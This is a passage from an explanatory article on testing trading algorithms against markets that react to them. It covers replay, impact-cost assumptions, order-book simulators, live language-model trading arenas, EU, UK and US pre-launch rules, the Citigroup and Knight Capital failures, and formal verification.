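Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the outside rate $\mu$ vary over time and used a statistical criterion to decide how much variation the data justified. They then rejected a branching ratio of 1 for the markets they studied, which supports the idea that changes in background activity explain part of the high estimates. However, a model that lets $\mu$ vary more freely will attribute more of any slow response to it, so the choice between the two explanations still depends partly on the model.

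Even a reliable estimate would not show that one trade caused another. If two programs respond to the same news, one after a tenth of a second and the other after two seconds, the model will count the slower program's trade as a response to the faster one's. This matters for a backtest because extra orders from the algorithm under test might have changed a trade that responded to earlier trades, but a trade that only responded to the news would probably have happened anyway.

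## Testing an algorithm against a market that responds

Price records don't show how other traders would have behaved if a new algorithm had been in the market, so every test has to assume how they would have responded. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) compared two approaches. Market replay feeds recorded orders to the algorithm, and the recorded traders do not respond to it. Interactive simulation uses artificial traders, who change their orders when the algorithm moves prices. Either approach can conceal flaws in a strategy, because a replayed market barely responds to the algorithm and artificial traders may not behave like real ones.

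Other tests make different assumptions:

| Test | What responds to the algorithm's orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market replay | Almost nothing | Other traders' orders never change |
| Replay with an impact formula | The price that the algorithm pays | Later prices usually stay as recorded |
| Queue-based simulator | The rate at which new orders arrive | Basic versions forget past trades |
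| Simulated population of traders | Each artificial trader's decisions | Many behaviours fit the same data |
| Simulator learned from order data | Every order that the model generates | The reactions can be unrealistic |
| Live trading with small sums | The real market | Small orders provoke little reaction |

### Market replay

Suppose buyers are waiting for 40 contracts at the best price when the algorithm adds an order to buy 5 more. A detailed replay puts the new order at the back of the queue and fills it once recorded sellers reach it. But the recorded traders still behave as if only 40 contracts were waiting. In a real market, a buyer who saw 45 might offer a higher price to get ahead of the queue, and the algorithm's order might never trade.

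Maciejewski (2026), in *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing*, replayed a year of E-mini trading to test an algorithm that copies other traders' limit orders. When a limit order arrives, the algorithm may place its own order behind it at the same price, and it withdraws that order soon after the other one trades or disappears. It copies about one order in 20. A more aggressive version follows completed trades instead, and about half of its contracts trade as soon as its orders arrive.

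In each test window, the algorithm bought 100 contracts and sold 100, starting both at the same moment. Maciejewski measured the cost as half the gap between the average purchase price and the average sale price:

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar P_{\text{buy}} - \bar P_{\text{sell}}\right).$$

A general rise in the market raises both averages, so most of its effect cancels out. Over more than 9,500 windows for each version, the patient version cost 0.0955 ticks per contract and the aggressive one 0.0952, both about $1.19. Buying or selling everything at once would have cost an average of 0.519 ticks.

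Replay works well for measuring the effect of speed. Maciejewski delayed the algorithm's orders, cancellations and market data by five milliseconds. The cost rose from 0.097 to 0.150 ticks for the patient version and from 0.087 to 0.296 ticks for the aggressive one, so the two versions cost about the same only if the trader is very fast.

The replay assumes that nobody reacts to the algorithm's trades, so it is less reliable when the algorithm does a larger share of the trading. With no delay, the patient version accounted for about 4.5 per cent of volume, and Maciejewski considers the assumption mild at that level. With a five-millisecond delay, its share reached 6.9 per cent because more of its orders traded on arrival. Maciejewski calls the assumption "strained" at that level, and the share was far higher in some windows.

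The replay also adds the algorithm's trades to the recorded volume, although in reality they would replace some of other people's trades. If the algorithm trades 100 contracts while others trade 2,140, its share in the replay is 4.46 per cent. If its trades had replaced 100 of the others' contracts, the total would be 2,140 and the share 4.67 per cent. Maciejewski calls the reported share an upper bound, but if the fills were the same and the total smaller, the true share would be higher.

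The missing reactions probably matter more than this error. With a daily volatility of 1 per cent, a volume of 2.4 million contracts and the index at 6,000, the square-root law predicts that buying 100 contracts moves the price by about 1.5 ticks, some 16 times the measured cost. This estimate is rough because the order is far smaller than those for which the law is reliable. Buying and selling equal amounts together would hide most of this effect even in a live market, since the two sides push the price in opposite directions. A fund that only wants to buy has no sales to offset its effect on the price.

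### Changing the cost assumptions on identical prices

The simplest correction to a replay charges the algorithm for its price impact and leaves the recorded prices alone. The formula used for that charge can change which strategy appears best. Xue (2026) found this in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* by testing twelve trading policies on identical simulated price paths under six sets of assumptions about how orders fill. Five of the policies used signals from language models, and seven followed fixed rules such as buy-and-hold or momentum. Each policy made 12 decisions about two assets, on ten price paths for each of three kinds of market.

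For a buyer, the simulation set the price at

$$p^{\text{exec}} = p^{\text{close}}\left(1 + \frac{\text{spread}}{2} + s_0 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + \lambda v\right).$$

Here $s_0$ is a fixed slippage of 2 basis points, $q/V$ is the order's share of the period's volume, and $v$ is the gap between the period's highest and lowest prices, as a fraction of the closing price. By default, the spread is zero, $\kappa$ is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The impact term adds only half a basis point to the cost of an order for 350 shares out of a volume of one million. The last term adds 20 basis points when the price range is 2 per cent.

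The near-ideal setting filled every order immediately and left out the spread, impact and price-range terms. The default setting delayed each order by one period, capped it at 5 per cent of volume and charged for impact. Three other settings each made one change to the default, setting the spread to 20 basis points, the delay to three periods or the cap to 1 per cent. The harshest setting made all three changes and doubled the impact coefficient.

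Xue compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares the near-ideal ranking with the default one.

| Simulated market | Agreement when ranked by Sharpe ratio | Agreement when ranked by total return |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Sudden jumps | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| High volatility | 0.21 | 0.70 |

In the high-volatility market, 26 of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 policies swapped order between near-ideal fills and the default setting. The five best policies under near-ideal fills all followed fixed rules. Under the default setting, every language-model policy moved up, and four of the top five used language models. The policy using glm-5 rose from sixth to first, while risk parity, which holds less of the more volatile assets, fell from first to sixth.

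The Sharpe ranking changed more than the return ranking because each ratio came from only 12 returns. A one-period delay changes which return a portfolio earns, and one unusual return can greatly change the estimated volatility. Harsher settings didn't always change the ranking more. In the high-volatility market, the harshest setting gave an agreement of 0.52.

These results do not show that language models trade better when costs are realistic, because the policies had similar Sharpe ratios with widely overlapping margins of error. The 95 per cent interval is 0.00 to 0.52 for the agreement of 0.21, and 0.48 to 0.94 for agreement in the calm market. With a fixed set of 11 policies, agreement in the high-volatility market rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. On real prices, agreement for the seven fixed-rule policies stayed between 0.71 and 0.90. A ranking based on two assets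 and 12 decisions is fragile in any case, and the fill assumptions were enough to overturn it.

A tester can't repair such a ranking afterwards by subtracting estimated costs, because each policy's own slippage and fill rate explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking. Language-model agents also see their updated portfolios before deciding again, so a delayed order can change their later choices. Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison under at least one plausible alternative.

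Market impact had almost no effect on the main experiment because each account held only 100,000 dollars. Xue also ran the fixed-rule policies with 30 million dollars, and the volume cap then limited between 33 and 95 per cent of their trades. The high-volatility agreement was 0.81 at both sizes. But both sizes used the same price path, so the larger account never traded at prices its own earlier orders had moved.

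### Simulators in which the order book reacts

A queue-reactive simulator generates new orders instead of replaying old ones. Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum introduced the approach in 2015, and Bodor and Carlier (2025) explain it in *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*. New limit orders, cancellations and market orders all change a queue of waiting orders, and the simulator assumes that the rate of each depends on the queue's current length.

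Estimating the rates only requires counting. Suppose a queue was five units long before 1,000 recorded events, of which 500 were new limit orders, 400 cancellations and 100 market orders. Suppose also that the average wait before an event was 0.2 seconds, so events arrived at five per second. The simulator then uses rates of 2.5 limit orders, 2 cancellations and 0.5 market orders per second whenever the queue is five units long. It draws a random event, updates the queue and repeats. If the algorithm being tested buys three of the five units, the simulator switches to the rates for a queue of two.

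The basic model treats each queue separately and ignores past events. Bodor and Carlier replaced the table of rates with a neural network that can also use other queues, the type of the previous event and the time of day. They trained it on three months of trading in German government bond futures and report that it reproduces the square-root law.

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, kept the simpler method but added a memory of past trades. They modelled four American shares priced at around 30 dollars, including Pfizer, using data from December 2023 to December 2025. The event rates depend on the spread and on the imbalance between the best queues,

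$$\text{Imb} = \frac{q_{\text{bid}} - q_{\text{ask}}}{q_{\text{bid}} + q_{\text{ask}}}.$$

With 900 shares wanted and 100 on offer, the imbalance is 0.8.

Without a memory, the simulator matched the real market's mix of events and average five-minute volatility, but it didn't reproduce the impact of a metaorder. When Noble and colleagues added one, the impact grew in proportion to the volume traded and the price stayed at its peak after the buying stopped, neither of which happens with real metaorders.

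To correct this, the simulator keeps a running total of recent buying and selling:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{t_k<t} \left(1+\frac{t-t_k}{\tau}\right)^{-3/2} \varepsilon_k\sqrt{V_k}.$$

Here $V_k$ is the size of trade $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is 1 for a buy and −1 for a sell, and $\tau$ is 50 seconds. A trade keeps about 35 per cent of its weight in $\phi_t$ after 50 seconds and 12.5 per cent after 150. When $\phi_t$ is positive, the simulator multiplies the weight of market sell orders by $e^{m\phi_t}$, with $m = 0.036$. Ten purchases of four units in quick succession bring $\phi_t$ to about 20, which roughly doubles the weight of market sell orders. The extra selling slows the price rise during the metaorder and brings the price down afterwards.

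Noble and colleagues then used the simulator to measure how much a strategy loses to its own market impact. One strategy bought when the imbalance exceeded 0.85 and sold when it fell below −0.85. Its trades counted towards $\phi_t$ in one set of runs but not in the other, while everyone else's trades counted in both. The strategy earned less when its own trades counted, and the gap widened as it was allowed to hold more shares. Order size made little difference, because the few shares available at the best price limited each trade.

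A second strategy followed an artificial signal that predicted prices. Its profit kept rising with the maximum permitted holding when the simulator ignored the strategy's impact on the market, but flattened or fell beyond a certain holding when the simulator included that impact. The researchers had built the signal into the simulated market, so the experiment tests how size affects profit, not whether such a signal exists in real markets.

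The simulator also allows for races between fast traders. An order's round trip to the exchange took about 29 microseconds, and about a quarter of recorded events followed the previous event by less than that. These events came too soon to be reactions to the previous one, and many were probably responses to the same signal. An order from the imbalance strategy fails if the next simulated event arrives within the round-trip time. This rule is crude because public data include only the orders that won the race.

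The strength of the memory is also uncertain. Noble and colleagues had no records of real metaorders, so they chose $m$ to match a theoretical curve for a metaorder lasting ten minutes. On that curve, 41 per cent of the peak impact remains ten minutes after the metaorder ends, and 21 per cent after 50 minutes. When they estimated the memory from ordinary trades, it decayed more slowly over the first few minutes. A fund with records of its own metaorders could fit the simulator to those.

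### Populations of artificial traders

A queue-reactive simulator models the rates at which orders arrive but not the traders who place them. Simulating the traders as well makes it possible to include borrowing limits, slow investors or rivals that learn, among other features. The forced-selling loop and the learning programs described earlier are small examples of this approach.

Choosing the mix of traders in the model is difficult. Bodor and Carlier note that the need to match many kinds of trader to real data has limited the practical use of such models. Suppose that after every 1 per cent rise, trend followers buy 1,000 contracts and contrarians sell 1,000. Their orders cancel out, so the price moves as it would if neither group existed. But if the contrarians stop after selling 5,000 contracts and a large buyer pushes the price up by 6 per cent, the trend followers' last 1,000 contracts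 are not offset, and the price rises further.

Two simulated markets can both match past prices but respond differently to a large order, so a tester who has only those prices can't tell which is more realistic. Account-level records, like those regulators used to study the Flash Crash, would help, but most testers have only anonymous data.

### Simulators learned from order data

A newer approach trains a neural network to predict the next message in a stream of orders, much as a language model predicts the next word. The network then generates its own stream, and a tester can insert extra orders. The network's reactions to those orders come from patterns in its training data, not from programmed rules.

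Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested whether those reactions resemble real market impact. They used five such networks, trained on orders for shares in eight American companies from 2022 to 2025, and tested them on January 2026 data for five shares. The training data included all five except Electronic Arts (EA).

The test has three phases:

1. The network runs freely, and the researchers compare its order flow and price movements with the real share's.
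2. The researchers insert a metaorder of 100 child orders, each of the share's median market-order size, and measure how the simulated price moves.
3. They insert a shorter metaorder of ten child orders, stop, and watch whether the price comes back.

The inserted orders make up a tenth of all market orders, so the network must generate nine market orders between two inserted ones. For the chipmaker AMD, market orders are about 2.3 per cent of messages, so this takes about $9/0.023 \approx 390$ messages, or about 40,000 over a whole metaorder. The researchers ran buying and selling versions and took half the difference, which removes any price drift common to both.

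Nigmatulin and colleagues ran each long metaorder twice from the same starting conditions to separate the direct impact of the inserted orders from other participants' reactions. In the visible run, the network's input included the inserted orders. In the blind run, the orders still traded in the simulated book, but the network's input omitted them. If the peak impact is 50 basis points in the visible run and 5 in the blind one, most of the impact in the visible run comes from the network's reactions.

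The visible impact was at least three times the blind impact in all 25 combinations of network and share, and more than ten times in 16 of them. The networks had therefore learned to react to large orders without being trained to. Plain replay showed no impact in the same test.

However, the reactions were too strong. The networks' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and every 95 per cent interval excluded the square-root law's 0.5. With an exponent of 0.9, an order four times as large moves the price about 3.5 times as far, instead of twice as far. The constant in the impact law was also too large. It was between 2.2 and 8.6 for AMD and reached 50 for EA, compared with about 0.5 in the published studies of real markets that the benchmark uses.

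The simulated prices didn't recover convincingly either. Real impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the metaorder, and to about half by ten times that length. For AMD, the impact in four of the five networks ended 15 to 36 per cent above its level when the buying stopped. In the fifth it ended 12 per cent below, but that network's price also drifted a long way when nobody inserted any orders, so the fall may not have been a recovery.

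The benchmark also included a basic queue-reactive simulator, which made the opposite error. Its constant for AMD was 0.09, less than a fifth of the real value. If the exponents were correct, a constant of 2 would make the amount a strategy can trade look a sixteenth of its true size, and a constant of 0.09 would make it look about 30 times too large. A fund could therefore reject or approve the same strategy depending on which simulator it used.

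A close match to real order flow didn't guarantee realistic impact. Among all the simulators tested on Microsoft shares, those whose messages looked most like the real ones tended to have impact exponents further from 0.5. On Google shares, the simulators with the most realistic messages tended to have exponents closer to 0.5.

Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks have too short a memory. To pull the price back after a metaorder, a network needs some record of the price before the order began, tens of thousands of messages earlier. Most of the networks worked with stretches of 500 messages. Two worked with 4,000 and did no better, but that is still only a tenth of the length of an AMD metaorder, so the explanation remains untested. The results also come from one month, one exchange and one rate of trading.

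### Reconstructing the price without the order

A fund that has already traded knows the price path $P^\pi$ that includes the effect of its orders and wants to estimate the path $P^0$ that would have occurred without them. Running a simulator twice, with and without the orders, poorly estimates the impact of a single trade because the two runs contain different random events, which can make the difference between the paths much larger than the impact.

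*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using the same randomness in both markets. The method can be pictured as a chart with time on the horizontal axis and random points scattered over it. A curve shows the rate at which, say, cancellations arrive. A cancellation happens wherever a point lies below the curve. The fund's orders change the length of the queue and therefore the height of the curve, but the points stay where they are.

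The market record shows when the events happened, but not how high their points were or where the points above the curve lay. Leclère and colleagues proved how to fill in the missing information at random in a way that is consistent with the record. In practice, the method compares the event rate with the fund's orders, $\bar\lambda$, with the rate $\lambda$ that would have applied without them:

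- It keeps each recorded event with probability $\lambda/\bar\lambda$, or always if $\lambda$ is the larger.
- If $\lambda$ is larger, it adds new events at the rate $\lambda - \bar\lambda$.

Suppose the fund's orders lengthened a queue, so that cancellations arrived at 4 a second instead of 3. The method keeps each recorded cancellation with a probability of three-quarters. If new limit orders arrived at 2 a second but would have arrived at 2.5 without the fund, the method adds one limit order every two seconds on average. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible paths without the fund, and so a range for the impact of that particular trade.

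In principle, the reconstruction removes the strategy's own effect from the prices recorded on live dates, which rerunning the backtest cannot do. It can also estimate how a different strategy would have performed on the same day.

Leclère and colleagues tried the method on E-mini data from 29 May 2025. The data were anonymous, so they invented a strategy by treating some of other traders' orders as if the strategy had placed them. It posted ten limit orders, of which three traded and seven were cancelled, and repeated this three times. The estimated impact peaked at about a third of a tick. Nobody can check this figure, because the strategy wasn't real and nobody knows how the price would have moved without those orders.

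The method is exact only within the fitted model. In the researchers' examples, the fund's orders change how often other people place and cancel limit orders, but not how often they send market orders. The model does not cover a rival who notices the fund and starts buying ahead of it. The reconstruction would treat that rival's purchases as ones that would have happened anyway, and so would underestimate the fund's impact.

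### Live tests of language-model agents

Live tests avoid the memory problem described earlier because the outcomes don't exist yet. *When Agents Trade* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in Agent Market Arena, where they trade shares and cryptocurrencies as news and prices arrive. It combined four agent designs with five language models and found that the design affected the results more than the model did. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days, trading American shares and contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Models that scored well on general chat rankings did not necessarily trade well.

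Both arenas used simulated money at live prices. The agents' orders never reached the market, so other traders could not respond to them. Like a replay of historical data, these tests could not measure market impact, even though the prices were generated while the tests ran.

Short live tests are also noisy. Over 50 trading days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2. If 21 independent agents with no skill traded for that long, the best would be expected to show a ratio of about 4.3 by luck. Real agents hold overlapping positions, which lowers this figure, but a leaderboard over such a period is still weak evidence of skill.

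Trading with real money exposes failures that a simulated exchange can miss, such as rejected orders and unexpected fees. Such failures partly explain why the live accounts described earlier fell short of their simulations. For 21 days, language-model agents on the cryptocurrency platform DX Terminal Pro managed 3,505 vaults, or accounts that users had funded with real money. Each vault makes many decisions, so researchers can count how often orders fail or agents ignore their instructions.

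The number of vaults helps much less in judging profit. Cryptocurrencies trade every day, so the standard error of one vault's annual Sharpe ratio over 21 days is about 4.2. If the vaults' returns were independent, averaging the ratios of all 3,505 would remove almost all of the noise. But if each pair of vaults has a correlation of 0.5, the average still has a standard error of about 2.9. Adding vaults would barely reduce that error because they all traded through the same three weeks, whereas a longer test would reduce it.

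Results from a small account are also a poor guide to how an algorithm will perform with a large one, because small orders barely move prices. For a token with a daily volume of 10 million dollars and a daily volatility of 5 per cent, the square-root law predicts that buying 1,000 dollars' worth would move the price by about 5 basis points, and buying a million dollars' worth would move it by about 158.

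A fleet can move the price more than any one of its accounts. If 350 vaults run similar agents and each buys 1,000 dollars of this token on the same day, the orders total 3.5 per cent of daily volume, and the predicted impact is about 94 basis points. Each vault's owner would see a much larger price move than their own small order would cause. Testing one vault at a time would miss this crowding effect.

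### Reactions learned from a market without the algorithm

Simulators usually base the market's reactions on data from a period when the new algorithm wasn't trading. Noble and colleagues found that the event probabilities in their model were almost the same in four separate half-years, so ordinary reactions may change slowly. But those periods contain the same kinds of trader, none of whom had traded against the new algorithm.

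The records can mislead even if no one changes their behaviour. Suppose the queue of sell orders shrank to two units on 100 occasions. On 80 of them, good news had brought in buyers, and the price then rose 56 times. On the other 20, an investor had bought for private reasons, and the price rose 8 times. A simulator based only on the length of the queue would put the probability of a rise at 64 per cent. If the algorithm shortens the queue without any news, the correct figure is 40 per cent. The simulator would exaggerate the algorithm's impact because its estimate includes the effect of news. This might also help explain why the learned simulators reacted too strongly, though Nigmatulin and colleagues did not test it.

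The error can go the other way for an unusually large order. If the longest run of buying in the training data lasted an hour, the simulator has no example of what market makers do after a day of it. They might widen their spreads or stop trading, as some did during the Flash Crash, while the simulator keeps filling orders at the rates it learned in calmer conditions.

After launch, the fund can refit the simulator to records of its own orders. It can also run a small experiment by deciding at random whether to send an order or wait. News is then equally likely in both cases, so the average difference in later prices measures the market's reaction to the order. The result holds only for the order sizes the fund tried and the rivals trading at the time, so the fund has to repeat the experiment if it doubles its orders or if rivals begin to recognise them.

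## What regulators require before and after an algorithm goes live

Firms that trade in the European Union must test an algorithm before it sends orders to an exchange, and again after any material change. The tests cover orderly trading, not profit. These rules allow a firm to launch a strategy that is certain to lose the firm's own money, provided the program works as intended, stays within its limits and does not contribute to disorderly trading.

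Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets out the general duties of firms that trade by algorithm. MiFID II has applied since January 2018. Trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, operate within limits and not send erroneous orders. A firm must also tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator can demand details of its strategies, limits and tests. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 contains the detailed procedures.

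Few automated strategies fall outside these duties. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets supervisor, trading counts as algorithmic if a program determines any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a person approves each order. Using a language model to suggest shares to a trader does not count unless the model also chooses how many to buy or a program then decides how to carry out the order.

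### Steps before and after launch

Under the delegated regulation, a firm has to take these steps:

1. Run a conformance test, which checks that the program works correctly with the exchange's systems.
2. Test the program in an environment separate from live trading. The firm must establish that the program does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets.
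3. Obtain authorisation from a person whom senior management has chosen for the task.
4. Launch with preset limits on the number of assets traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of exchanges used.
5. Check every order automatically before it leaves the firm, using price limits, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages. A throttle must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff turns it back on.
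6. Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and keep a kill function that can cancel all of the firm's waiting orders at once.
7. Assess and validate the systems, algorithms and controls every year.

The yearly assessment includes a stress test in which the firm's systems must cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test measures computing capacity and does not simulate prices falling in response to the firm's orders. Doubling may also be too little after a quiet half-year. In the 14 seconds before the low of the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders alone traded E-mini contracts at almost 20 times the whole market's average pace over the previous three days.

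The second step comes closest to addressing reflexivity, because whether a program contributes to disorder depends on how other traders respond to it. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so a firm might rely on a replay in which nobody responds. Under a companion regulation, 2017/584, exchanges must give members access to a test facility and require them to certify that they have tested their algorithms for the risk of contributing to disorder, and to explain how. European firms therefore already sign a kind of certificate, but they don't have to list the rivals or market conditions for which it holds.

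### Retesting after a change

An ESMA briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Examples include changing the rules that set the price or size of orders, trading new assets, switching data suppliers, changing risk thresholds and retraining a machine-learning component. The briefing is not binding, and it recommends only that firms consider retesting after such changes.

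It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains a program every week and each version places orders 2 per cent larger than the last. Each change looks minor, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large and, under the square-root law, each one moves the price about 1.7 times as far.

The definition is hard to apply to a program that learns while it trades, because each update is a form of retraining. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* that neither MiFID II nor the delegated regulation mentions artificial intelligence, but ESMA expects firms to cover it in their yearly self-assessments. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says that compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the systems,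 and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, argued for a higher standard for managers. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) pointed out that one simple explanation can fit several neural networks that differ in subtle ways. He argued that if a network causes a loss by departing from its simplified explanation, the manager who chose the network is responsible.

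### A typing error in London

ESMA wrote part of its guidance in response to a sudden fall in Nordic shares on 2 May 2022. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

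The selling algorithm worked as intended, but the checks made before it ran were inadequate. A warning appeared on the trader's screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading all of it. A limit that rejected any basket above one billion dollars would have stopped the order without using market data. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Citigroup about 62 million pounds in 2024.

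Britain copied the delegated regulation into its own law when it left the EU, and the FCA reviewed firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. So far the FCA plans to apply its existing powers to AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers. The FCA holds senior managers personally responsible for their firms' AI systems, and it intends to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

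### American rules and the Flash Crash

American regulators rely more on checks by brokers and trading halts at exchanges than on tests before launch. The SEC's market access rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so in the broker's name. These brokers must block any order that would breach a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks erroneous, or appears to duplicate another order by mistake. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

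The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the 6 May crash that directly prompted several other American measures.

| Measure | Date | Response to the Flash Crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Proposed January 2010, adopted November 2010 | No |
| Five-minute pauses in single shares | From June 2010 | Yes |
| Ban on stub quotes | From December 2010 | Yes |
| Price bands, replacing the pauses | From April 2013 | Yes |
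| Lower thresholds for market-wide halts | From April 2013 | Yes, but the halts date from after the 1987 crash |
| Regulation AT | Proposed 2015, withdrawn 2020 | Partly |

The price bands prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent either way. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A share worth 40 dollars can therefore no longer trade at one cent, as some shares did in 2010.

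The bands limit how fast a share falls but not how far, because the average follows the price. A share that falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute is only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it could lose 18 per cent in 20 minutes without a pause. A share that followed the E-mini's path on 6 May would have been less than 4 per cent below the average at the low, so the band probably would not have stopped it.

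Market-wide halts stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The Dow was down just over 9 per cent at its worst on 6 May, so there was no market-wide halt. The S&P 500 fell about 8.6 per cent at its low that day, which would trigger a halt under the present rule.

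In futures, where the crash started, the CFTC proposed rules closer to the European approach. Regulation AT would have required automated traders to test their algorithms and use pre-trade controls, and some proprietary trading firms to register. It would also have given the CFTC access to source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly because the code contains their trade secrets. A revised version in 2016 kept this access but required the commissioners to vote on it, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. The principles that replaced it require exchanges to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, but let them decide how.

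### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes because of a software fault. According to an SEC order of October 2013, Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones. A technician failed to install the code on one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

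The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started again. It was supposed to stop once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending child orders for customers whose orders were already filled.

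The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and short about $3.15 billion of others. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too. Knight's trades also pushed prices against it. In 37 of the companies, they made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent.

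A backtest of Knight's trading methods could not have found the fault, because the eighth server was running a program that Knight did not mean to use. Simple limits could have contained the fault. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, but reaching it did not block further orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so a working limit would have blocked further orders in less than a second.

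Several of the European steps address this kind of failure, especially the throttle on repeated executions. The kill function might have done less, since the regulation defines it as the power to cancel waiting orders and Knight's orders traded almost immediately. Knight was already subject to the market access rule, and the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under that rule. Staff could have detected the error using only the firm's own information, by comparing the shares customers had ordered with the shares Knight had bought.

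### Losses when every firm follows its rules

On 6 May 2010, the mutual fund's sell program ran as configured, and its orders were a legitimate hedge. The heaviest losses in August 2007 and February 2018 also came from programs and products that followed their rules.

Order checks miss such cases, as in the earlier example of 100 leveraged funds. Each fund's forced sale is small, correctly priced and sent once, so it passes every check on the list, but together the sales roughly double the fall.

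To keep the total fall below 3 per cent, the loop factor would have to stay below one third. With leverage of 5 and a market depth of 4 billion dollars, the funds could then together hold at most 333 million dollars of the shares, enough for 66 funds with 5 million each. A 67th identical fund would push the total over the limit, but a regulator who examined it alone would have no reason to refuse it.

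A recent example comes from government bond markets, where hedge funds use a lot of borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that these funds contributed to a rise in French yields when they cut their leverage. The effect on other markets was limited. The report's account does not suggest that any firm's software failed.

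### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas a test runs the program only on chosen inputs. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich described how they applied formal verification to finance with a system called Imandra. They concentrated on market infrastructure, such as the rules that exchanges and private trading venues use to match orders.

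One of their examples was the ranking of orders in a private venue run by UBS, as the bank had described it to regulators. A ranking should be transitive, meaning that if order A goes ahead of B, and B ahead of C, then A goes ahead of C. Imandra found orders for which this was not true.

The problem arises easily. Suppose a venue ranks buy orders by price, but puts the larger order first when two prices are within one cent of each other.

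| Order | Price (dollars) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.02 | 100 |
| B | 10.01 | 200 |
| C | 10.00 | 300 |

B goes ahead of A because it is larger, and C goes ahead of B for the same reason. But A goes ahead of C because its price is two cents higher, so no order is first. Ordinary tests might never include such a combination, but a successful proof rules it out.

For a trading algorithm, a useful property would be a limit $H$ on the position it can hold:

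$$|h_t(\pi, P)| \le H \quad \text{for every price path } P \text{ and every time } t.$$

This claim concerns only what the program does, so a proof of it holds on every path, including those that the algorithm's own orders or its rivals have changed.

A proof about an algorithm's code cannot establish its profit, because profit depends on how prices move. If an algorithm can hold at most 1,000 E-mini contracts worth 55,000 dollars each, it can lose at most 2.75 million dollars in a 5 per cent fall and 11 million in a 20 per cent fall, but the code does not determine which fall will occur. Proving that an algorithm will not push the price down by 3 per cent requires a mathematical model of how other traders respond, and the result is only as reliable as that model. One could have proved that the 2010 sell program's target never exceeded 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, but that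 would not have shown how far its selling would move the price.

A proof also covers only the program it was written for. Even if Knight had proved its new code correct, the eighth server would still have run the old code. For agents based on large language models, nobody can currently prove that the model's own decisions are correct, because the model is too large and nobody can fully specify what it should do. It is more practical to prove the correctness of the short program that sits between the model and the exchange and rejects orders above a limit.

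### The case for conditional certificates

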